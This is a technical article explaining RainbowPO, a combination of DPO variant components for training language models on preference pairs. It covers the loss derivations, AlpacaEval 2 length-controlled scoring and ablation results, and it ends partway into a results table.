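# RainbowPO: which components of DPO variants improve preference training

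## Background: DPO, its variants and how they are scored

RainbowPO is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so that the model gives more answers of the preferred kind. It is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs, without a separate reinforcement learning step. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), a team of seven from Columbia University and the American bank Capital One, introduced the method in *RainbowPO* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The same team had earlier surveyed the field in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

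The RainbowPO experiments started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model was scored on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Llama3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 22.92% before further training and 51.66% after training with RainbowPO, slightly better than parity with GPT-4 Turbo. Plain DPO achieves about two thirds of that gain, so RainbowPO's advantage over DPO is roughly ten percentage points.

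### From preferences to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores the quality of each answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss can replace both stages.

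The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

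The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers) that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. Without the penalty the model could drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-reward answers.

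This maximization has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective shows why. For any one prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference policy with more weight on answers that have higher rewards. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute for a language model, so the formula had been of little practical use.

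Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome constant depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of the two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability that contains nothing but the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under the first to its probability under the second. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences then means minimizing

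$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The log ratio inside the loss acts as an implicit reward, which is high when the trained model makes an answer more likely than the reference policy did. Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by a quantity depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that the log ratio can represent every class of reward functions that are equivalent in this sense. The penalty on drift still applies implicitly, through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

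The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference policy. In the RLHF objective it multiplies the divergence penalty, and in the DPO loss it multiplies the log ratios. DPO assigns a preference a probability of 73% when the scaled difference between the two log ratios is 1. This requires an unscaled difference of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 with $\beta = 0.01$. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must therefore move much further from its starting point to reach the same probability.

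Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how badly the implicit reward misorders the pair, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

### Many variants, few fair comparisons

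Nearly every step of DPO's derivation involves a choice, and within about a year many researchers had proposed alternatives. Some objected to the preference model; identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, drops Bradley-Terry and uses a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two log ratios toward a fixed target. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's inventors worried that DPO regularizes too weakly and can produce a policy that always gives the same answer.

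Other variants drop the reference policy, which takes up memory during training and is not used when the finished model writes text. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores an answer by its average log probability per token and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds an odds-ratio penalty on rejected answers to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that one stage of training replaces two. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on machine translation, introduced CPO, which compares raw log probabilities and adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer.

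Papers that introduced a DPO variant typically reported that it beat DPO. Their results were hard to compare because almost everything else differed besides the loss. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral models on existing preference datasets, and their best model scored 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues' best model scored 72.4%, but it started from Gemma 2, a newer and stronger base, and its score is length-controlled, while the 12.20% is raw. The gap between the two scores is therefore not evidence about which loss is better.

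The data differed too. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues had the model generate five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a separate reward model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. Switching to a stronger reward model improved results significantly without changing the loss. Tuning matters as much. The same group found that careful tuning was essential for every method they tried, including DPO, so a carelessly tuned DPO baseline can make any new method look good. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a DPO run on Llama-2 produced a model whose output they could not evaluate.

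The ranking of two methods can depend on the metric, even within one experiment. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with both CPO and DPO, CPO had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8% to 24.9%), but DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate (26.8% to 23.8%). Baseline scores also differ between papers. Meng and colleagues measured 26.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct before preference training, three points above the figure in *RainbowPO* for the same model and benchmark.

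### The Rainbow precedent

Reinforcement learning had been in a similar position some years earlier. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen by estimating how much future score each possible move would bring. Researchers then published improvements to it, mostly one at a time. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) chose six that addressed different weaknesses and combined them in one agent.

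They tested it on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average score of a human expert. The median score was 223%, against 79% for the original DQN and 164% for the best single-improvement agent in the comparison. In an ablation, they removed one component at a time from the full agent and measured how much performance fell. Two components contributed much of the performance. Prioritized replay revisits more often the past moves from which the agent has most to learn, and multi-step learning counts the rewards of several moves ahead. The full agent beat the versions without either of them in 53 of the 57 games.

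Other components contributed far less to the combined agent than they had on their own. Removing the dueling architecture, a network design that estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each move, made no significant difference to the median score, although a DQN with that design had scored well above the plain one. Double Q-learning, which corrects overestimated values, also added little. Hessel and colleagues suspected that another part of the combined agent, which capped the range of predicted returns, was already limiting the overestimates.

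An ablation's ranking of components may also not hold outside the setting in which it was measured. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work by Obando-Ceron and Castro, who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions among the same components.

Zhao and colleagues adopted both the name and the design. They sorted the differences between DPO and about ten of its variants into seven components, then asked which components improve the trained model when everything else stays fixed, and whether the useful ones still help when combined. They used one base model, one set of prompts, one training library and, for nearly all of their conclusions, one benchmark.

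### AlpacaEval 2 and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test and GPT-4 Turbo each answer every instruction, and a judge, by default also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, the software shuffles the order of the answers so that any bias toward the first position doesn't favor either model, and it records the judge's preference as a probability instead of a yes or no. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by construction, so a win rate of 50% means parity with it.

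The documentation also defines the standard error reported with each win rate. This standard error reflects how much preferences vary from one instruction to another. It does not account for variation between training runs of the same model, which matters when two methods are a point or two apart.

Raw win rates are known to be biased because the judge favors long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of length by adding one line to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. The model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when instructed to be concise, and 64.3% when instructed to give as much detail as possible.

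Their remedy was to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, in which the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

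The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the overall quality difference between the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers and "std" is the standard deviation of their length difference. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, estimated once across all models on the leaderboard.

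To compute the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. With this correction, the concise and verbose versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a gap of 9.7 points that is much narrower than before. The correction raises the scores of models with short answers. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters against 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

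The corrected ranking also agrees better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07, as reported by Dubois and colleagues). These models differ widely in strength, so the correlation is weaker evidence about small gaps between near-identical models, such as those trained with different DPO variants.

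Zhao and colleagues scored their models a second time with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the judge, partly so that the results would not depend on one judge's quirks. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, a judge built on Llama 3 70B agrees with the majority of human annotators 67.5% of the time, about as often as one human annotator agrees with the others (65.7%). However, when two answers differ noticeably in length, it picks the longer one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for people, so raw win rates under this judge need particularly careful interpretation.

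## What the algebra shows: seven components and one combined loss

DPO's loss reduces each pair of answers to one number, the score

$$s = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l),$$

and then applies $-\log \sigma(s)$, which falls as the score rises. Of the seven components that Zhao and colleagues identified, length normalization, the reference policy, the margin and contextual scaling all change the score. The link function is whatever takes the place of $-\log \sigma$. Rejection sampling changes the training pairs and leaves the loss alone, and the added supervised loss is a separate term.

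### The seven components

Length normalization divides an answer's log ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$. DPO with this change alone is LN-DPO, whose score is

$$s_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \rho(y_l).$$

The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Suppose training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.01. A 200-token answer then has a log ratio of 2, and a 400-token answer has a log ratio of 4. Dividing by length gives 0.01 for both. Such small values need a much larger $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for DPO and $\beta = 10$ for LN-DPO. Other groups use the same loss. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits it to Ahrabian and colleagues, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training a language model with it at $\beta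 = 5$.

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives an informal justification for dividing by length. Many preference datasets, including the one used for RainbowPO, take their labels from a model judge, which tends to give longer answers higher rewards. If the judge's reward is the answer's length times some underlying quality, dividing by length recovers the quality. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) points out that the normalized loss corresponds to maximizing the average reward per token, not the total reward of the answer, so the division also changes the goal of training.

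R-DPO instead subtracts a penalty proportional to length, $c|y|$, from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation with the penalized reward gives a score of $s + c(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, the form Meng and colleagues print. Zhao and colleagues print a minus sign before the length term, which would favor longer answers.

The link function $f$ turns the score $s$ into a loss. DPO uses the logistic function $-\log\sigma(s)$, and IPO uses the squared function $(s - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. SLiC-HF, another method for training on preference pairs, uses the hinge function $\max(0, \delta - s)$, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once its score reaches $\delta$.

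A margin $\gamma$ replaces $s$ with $s - \gamma$, so the preferred answer must lead by $\gamma$ more to reach the same loss. The margin is also called home advantage, because it gives the rejected answer a head start, like that of a home team. SimPO uses one constant margin for all pairs, while ODPO uses a separate margin for each pair that grows with the difference in quality between the two answers.

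DPO uses the starting model as its reference policy. CPO, ORPO and SimPO have no reference policy and use an answer's log probability instead of its log ratio. Contextual scaling, used in MallowsPO and WPO, multiplies the score by a factor $\phi(x)$ that varies from pair to pair.

Rejection sampling comes from RSO, whose inventors argued that DPO's derivation calls for answers drawn from the optimal policy, which the training data do not provide. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the starting model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model ranks them. The method then keeps each answer with probability $\exp((P-1)/\tau)$, where $P$ is the answer's percentile in the ranking. At their setting of $\tau = 0.2$, it always keeps the top answer, keeps the median answer 8% of the time and keeps the lowest less than 1% of the time. The best and worst of the kept answers form the training pair.

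Finally, an added supervised loss, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, rewards the model directly for making the preferred answer more likely.

| Method | Length norm. | Link | Margin | Reference policy | Contextual scaling | Rejection sampling | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | logistic | – | starting model | – | – | – |
| SLiC-HF | – | hinge | – | starting model | – | – | yes |
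| IPO | – | squared | – | starting model | – | – | – |
| CPO | – | logistic | – | none | – | – | yes |
| RSO | – | logistic or hinge | – | starting model | – | yes | – |
| ODPO | – | logistic | yes | starting model | – | – | – |
| ORPO | yes | logistic | – | none | implicit | – | yes |
| WPO | – | logistic | – | starting model | yes | – | – |
| MallowsPO | – | logistic | – | starting model | yes | – | – |
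| SimPO | yes | logistic | yes | none | – | – | – |
| RainbowPO | yes | logistic | – | mixed | yes | – | – |

Some entries are judgment calls. IPO's target of ½ and SLiC-HF's $\delta$ both work much like margins, but Zhao and colleagues count them as part of the link function. They list the starting model as SLiC-HF's reference policy because the supervised term uses answers from it. However, the part of the loss that compares two answers contains only the trained model's probabilities.

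### ORPO as a length-normalized loss

The entries for ORPO are less obvious than the rest, because its loss contains odds instead of log ratios. Let $\ell_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be an answer's average log probability per token under the trained model, and let $p = e^{\ell_\theta}$, with $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the two answers. ORPO's preference term is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

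Zhao and colleagues proved that if the preferred answer already has the higher average, this term is at most

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{1-p_l}\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\right).$$

The bound has the form of a length-normalized loss with no reference policy, where $1/(1-p_l)$ replaces $\beta$. This factor depends on the rejected answer, so the table lists ORPO's contextual scaling as implicit.

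The bound follows from the convexity of the log odds as a function of $\ell_\theta$. Their slope is $1/(1-p)$, which rises with $p$, so the curve lies on or above its tangent at the rejected answer. Replacing the curve with the tangent can therefore only lower the score and raise the loss. This holds on both sides of the tangent point, so the bound applies even when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the paper's assumption is unnecessary.

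For average log-probabilities of −0.80 and −0.90, ORPO's exact score is 0.175 and the bound gives 0.169. This gap shrinks with the square of the difference between the averages, so the two losses are nearly equal when the averages are close. They are still different losses, and the factor $1/(1-p_l)$ changes as the model trains.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) reports a related result, using an algorithm that reduces preference losses to a standard form. SimPO and ORPO reduce to the same form because ORPO's odds increase with the average log probability that SimPO uses, so both methods rank any two answers in the same order. Gaikwad's definition of equivalence covers rankings and optimal decisions but not gradients, so two equivalent losses can still produce different models. The analysis also leaves out SimPO's margin, the part of SimPO that matters most for RainbowPO.

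### From SimPO's margin to a mixed reference policy

Zhao and colleagues found that adding a margin to DPO did not help, and looked for another explanation of its role in SimPO. Let $\Delta_\theta = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$ be the preferred answer's lead in average log probability under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ its lead under the reference policy. The two scores are then

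$$s_{\text{LN}} = \beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad s_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\Delta_\theta - \gamma.$$

LN-DPO subtracts an amount that depends on the pair, while SimPO subtracts the same amount for every pair. If LN-DPO's reference policy were a hypothetical $\pi_\gamma$ under which the preferred answer always leads by exactly $\gamma/\beta$, its score would become $\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta(\gamma/\beta)$, which is SimPO's. We can therefore read SimPO as having a hypothetical reference policy that ranks every training pair correctly. Training doesn't require building this policy, because only its lead enters the loss.

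The next step blends the two reference policies, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \pi_\gamma(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Taking logs turns the product into a weighted sum, so the preferred answer's lead under the blend is $\alpha\Delta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\gamma/\beta$. Using this lead in LN-DPO's score gives

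$$s_{\text{mix}} = \beta\Delta_\theta - \alpha\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma = \alpha\, s_{\text{LN}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{SimPO}}.$$

The mixed score is therefore a weighted average of the other two. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives LN-DPO and $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO. Zhao and colleagues first tuned $\gamma$ with $\alpha = 0$, then tuned $\alpha$. They settled on $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta = 10$.

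Consider a pair whose average log probabilities are −0.80 (preferred) and −0.90 (rejected) under the trained model, and −0.85 and −0.88 under the reference policy. The leads are $\Delta_\theta = 0.10$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 0.03$, and the scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{LN}} &= 10 \times 0.10 - 10 \times 0.03 = 0.70,\\
s_{\text{SimPO}} &= 10 \times 0.10 - 0.1 = 0.90,\\
s_{\text{mix}} &= 0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.85.
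\end{aligned}$$

LN-DPO gives the lowest score because the reference policy already favored the preferred answer, and LN-DPO subtracts that full lead from the trained model's lead. The mixed loss subtracts only a quarter of it.

The same formula can be read more simply, without a hypothetical policy. *AlphaPO* (2025) proves that adding a reference policy to SimPO is the same as giving each pair its own margin. RainbowPO's margin for a pair is $\alpha\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\gamma$. In the example it is 0.15, half from the reference policy and half from the constant.

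*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also interprets SimPO's margin as a hidden reference policy, but identifies that policy with a uniform distribution. This is hard to accept literally, because a policy that gives every token the same probability also gives every answer the same average log probability, so its margin would be zero. AlphaDPO's own margin depends on how far the trained model has moved from the reference policy. As a result, the reference policy has opposite effects on the margin in RainbowPO and AlphaDPO. When the reference policy already ranks a pair correctly, RainbowPO raises the pair's margin, while AlphaDPO lowers it if the trained model's probabilities stay the same.

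### Contextual scaling and the full loss

The factor $\phi(x)$ comes from *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *RainbowPO*. *MallowsPO* argues that Bradley-Terry does not account for how much people agree. Most people give the same answer to "1 + 1 = ?", but not to a question about the best American city to live in.

Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with the Mallows model, a probability distribution over rankings in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central one. A dispersion index between 0 and 1 sets how spread out the rankings are. Near 0, nearly everyone agrees on the central ranking, and at 1, all rankings are equally likely. If distance is measured by squared differences in rank, DPO's derivation needs almost no changes, and the score gains a factor of −2 times the log of the dispersion index. Chen and colleagues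 write $\phi$ for the index, but *RainbowPO* uses $\phi$ for the resulting factor, so a high $\phi$ in *RainbowPO* means strong agreement.

Nobody observes the dispersion index, so Chen and colleagues estimated it from the uncertainty of the starting model. In Zhao and colleagues' notation,

$$\phi(x) = -\log\!\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big[H(Y_{i+1} \mid y_{w,i}) + H(Y_{i+1} \mid y_{l,i})\big]}{2\log n}\right).$$

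Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's next-token prediction, $N$ is the length of the longer answer, and $n$ is the number of possible token sequences of that length. The fraction is the model's uncertainty relative to the maximum possible. A low fraction gives a high $\phi$.

This is a rough proxy, because a model can be uncertain about wording when people agree on the substance. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate matched the true dispersion in simulated rankings, which doesn't test it against human disagreement. Their examples are plausible, though. A question about the capital of Kentucky had a high factor, and one about how to get over a fear had a low one.

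*MallowsPO* also multiplies the estimate by a constant, chosen so that the average factor over the dataset is 1. On a set of film reviews, nearly all factors then fell between 0.8 and 1.2. *RainbowPO* omits this constant from its formula. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, the formula gives a factor of about 3.2. Adding contextual scaling would then more than triple every score, so any change in results might come from the larger scale rather than from the differences between pairs.

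With all the parts in place, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RainbowPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}\, f\!\left[\phi(x)\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|^{\eta}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|^{\eta}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 or 0 switches length normalization on or off, and the dataset $\mathcal{D}^*$ can come from rejection sampling. The formula has no term for an added supervised loss. The published version has an additional minus sign in front, which would reverse the direction of training if $f$ is $-\log\sigma$, as the paper defines it earlier. The version that Zhao and colleagues adopted uses the logistic link, length normalization and ordinary pairs:

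$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\phi(x)\big[\beta\Delta_\theta - \alpha\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma\big]\Big).$$

Because $\phi$ is outside the brackets, it scales the margin too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a loss with a similar structure that divides both the length-normalized score and the margin by an uncertainty estimate.

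For the pair above, a factor of 1.2 raises the mixed score from 0.85 to 1.02, and a factor of 0.8 lowers it to 0.68. The strength of the training signal is the slope of the loss, $\phi\,\sigma(-\phi s_{\text{mix}})$, which is 0.318 for a factor of 1.2 and 0.269 for a factor of 0.8. The pair with more agreement therefore has about 18% more influence on that training step.

This advantage ends once $\phi s_{\text{mix}}$ exceeds about 1.28. Increasing $\phi$ beyond that point weakens the signal, because the loss treats the pair as already learned. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a high $\phi$ as strengthening the effect of alignment, which fits only the early part of training. Chen and colleagues proved that applying $\phi$ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty on drift from the reference policy. A high $\phi$ therefore acts like a high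 $\beta$, so the model learns the pair quickly but does not have to move as far from the reference policy.

### Gaps in the derivation

Zhao and colleagues do not carry out the checks that follow. The most easily fixed problem is in the definition of $\pi_\gamma$. The paper defines it by

$$\frac{\pi_\gamma(y_w \mid x)^{1/|y_w|}}{\pi_\gamma(y_l \mid x)^{1/|y_l|}} = \exp(\gamma),$$

which makes the preferred answer's lead $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma/\beta$. The loss multiplies the lead by $\beta$, so it would subtract $\beta\gamma$. In the worked pair that is 1.0 instead of 0.1, and SimPO's score would be 0 instead of 0.90. The ratio has to be $\exp(\gamma/\beta)$ to recover SimPO exactly. Wu and colleagues define the margin in this way, as $\beta$ times a difference in log probabilities. The practical loss in *RainbowPO* subtracts $(1-\alpha)\gamma$, which agrees with the corrected ratio,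 so the slip affects only the explanation. The corrected ratio also shows how modest the hypothetical policy is. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$ it is 1.01, so the typical token of a preferred answer is only 1% more likely than that of a rejected one.

Length normalization causes a deeper problem. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels in plain DPO, but not here. Dividing the reward by length also divides $\beta\log Z(x)$ by length, and the difference between the two answers then contains

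$$\beta \log Z(x) \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right),$$

which vanishes only if the answers are equally long or $Z(x) = 1$. LN-DPO leaves this term out. It is thus a modification of DPO's loss, not a consequence of DPO's derivation. Malladi notes that $Z(x)$ may not even be finite unless something limits the length of answers or the reward falls with length. Ignoring such constants may have costs in ordinary DPO as well. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links the lack of a term for them to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred answers falls during training.

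The blended reference policy also needs its own constant, $C(x)$, to make its probabilities add up to one, and an exact calculation would add $\beta \log C(x)\,(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$ to the mixed score. The constant equals 1 at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, so the formula is exact for SimPO and for LN-DPO with its usual reference policy. For values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $C(x)$ is below 1 whenever the two policies differ, and the missing term is positive if the preferred answer is longer. Its size is unknown because $\pi_\gamma$ is hypothetical. If $\log C(x)$ were −10, with a preferred answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200, the term would be 0.25, which is substantial compared with a score of 0.85.

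Some datasets also have no valid $\pi_\gamma$. Suppose a dataset compares every pair among three answers to one prompt, with A preferred to B and both preferred to C. If A leads B by $\gamma/\beta$ and B leads C by the same amount, A must lead C by $2\gamma/\beta$, but the definition requires that lead to be $\gamma/\beta$ too. The ordinary dataset for RainbowPO has one pair per prompt, so it avoids this conflict.

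The practical loss is still usable, since it is a well-defined formula and experiments can show whether it works. The gaps weaken the claim that it works by supplying a better reference policy, but they don't affect its interpretation as SimPO with a margin for each pair.

### What "orthogonal" means

Zhao and colleagues call the components mathematically orthogonal, meaning that each has its own place in the formula, so a researcher can switch one on or off without changing the others. This does not imply that their effects on the trained model add up.

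The components interact even in the formula. The margin enters only through the mixed reference policy, with weight $1-\alpha$, so it has no effect at $\alpha = 1$. The factor $\phi$ rescales both $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Length normalization changes the scale of the log ratios so much that the best $\beta$ rose a thousandfold, and a margin that suits one scale may not suit the other. The logistic function also links the components, because a change that raises a pair's score reduces how much the model learns from that pair. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the components are not independent in practice either. Rejection sampling slightly improved plain DPO but made LN-DPO worse.

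## What the paper's experiments show

Zhao and colleagues built their training pairs as Meng and colleagues did. Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model called ArmoRM ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of roughly 60,000. The model wrote no new answers during training. By default, each run made three passes (epochs) over the data.

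For AlpacaEval 2, each trained model generated its answers with sampling settings that made it nearly always choose the most likely next token. The two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-70B-Instruct, each gave every model an LC win rate and a raw win rate. Scores below are GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rates unless otherwise stated.

### Adding one component at a time

The first experiments added single components to the DPO baseline, which scores 41.88%, and then to LN-DPO, which scores 44.27%. The table gives the change in the LC win rate and the average change over all four scores, in percentage points.

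| Component | On DPO: LC | On DPO: average | On LN-DPO: LC | On LN-DPO: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +1.76 | – | – |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +0.16 | +1.65 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +0.09 | −1.05 | −0.93 |
| Reference policy mixing | −1.70 | +0.04 | +3.18 | +1.59 |
| Margin | −0.18 | −0.74 | −1.50 | −0.51 |
| Squared link | −2.35 | −1.71 | – | – |
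| Supervised loss | – | – | −4.37 | −2.26 |

The paper reports an average of −1.21 for the squared link, but the four changes it lists average −1.71. The logistic link did better by either average.

Only length normalization raised all four scores when added to plain DPO. Zhao and colleagues write that mixing and contextual scaling also help on their own, but each raised only the LC win rate under the Llama judge (by 2.89 points for mixing and 2.28 for scaling) and lowered the other three scores.

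Mixing did much better on top of LN-DPO, and the formula suggests a reason. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 300, and the starting model gives every token a log probability of −0.8. The preferred answer's total log probability is then 80 lower, only because it is longer. Plain DPO subtracts the reference policy's log probabilities in full, so this difference cancels at the start of training. Mixing with $\alpha = 0.25$ subtracts only a quarter of them. With the paper's settings for this run ($\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.1$), the pair starts with a score of

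$$0.75 \times (0.01 \times (-80) - 0.1) = -0.675,$$

as if the model had ranked it wrongly. If the rejected answer were the longer one, the score would start at +0.525. The loss would therefore train almost twice as hard on pairs with a longer preferred answer. Dividing by length removes this distortion, because the two answers have the same average log probability per token.

The result of adding a margin to plain DPO is weak evidence about the effect of margins, because the run used a margin of only $\gamma = 0.001$ and also halved the baseline's $\beta$, to 0.005. A margin that small changes the strength of the training signal by at most 0.00025, so the smaller $\beta$ or chance variation must account for nearly all of the difference, including a drop of 2.44 points in the raw win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Better evidence comes from a separate sweep, in which performance fell steadily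 as Zhao and colleagues raised the margin in plain DPO toward 0.5.

Rejection sampling improved three of the four scores on plain DPO but lowered all four on LN-DPO. The chosen temperature, $\tau = 0.2$, was the lowest value on the plotted scale, so a stricter filter might have worked better. The paper states in its discussion of the results that rejection sampling can improve DPO, but it states in its conclusion that rejection sampling brings no improvement alone or in combination.

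### Building up RainbowPO and taking it apart

Zhao and colleagues next added the three chosen components in sequence, along with a change to the learning-rate warm-up, the period at the start of training when the step size rises to its full value. They changed the warm-up, which is a training setting and not part of the loss, from 10% of training to a fixed 150 steps. They then removed each component in turn from the finished method. Lengths are in characters.

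| Configuration | GPT-4 Turbo LC | GPT-4 Turbo raw | Llama3-70B LC | Llama3-70B raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO baseline | 41.88 | 42.29 | 57.78 | 57.96 | 2,169 |
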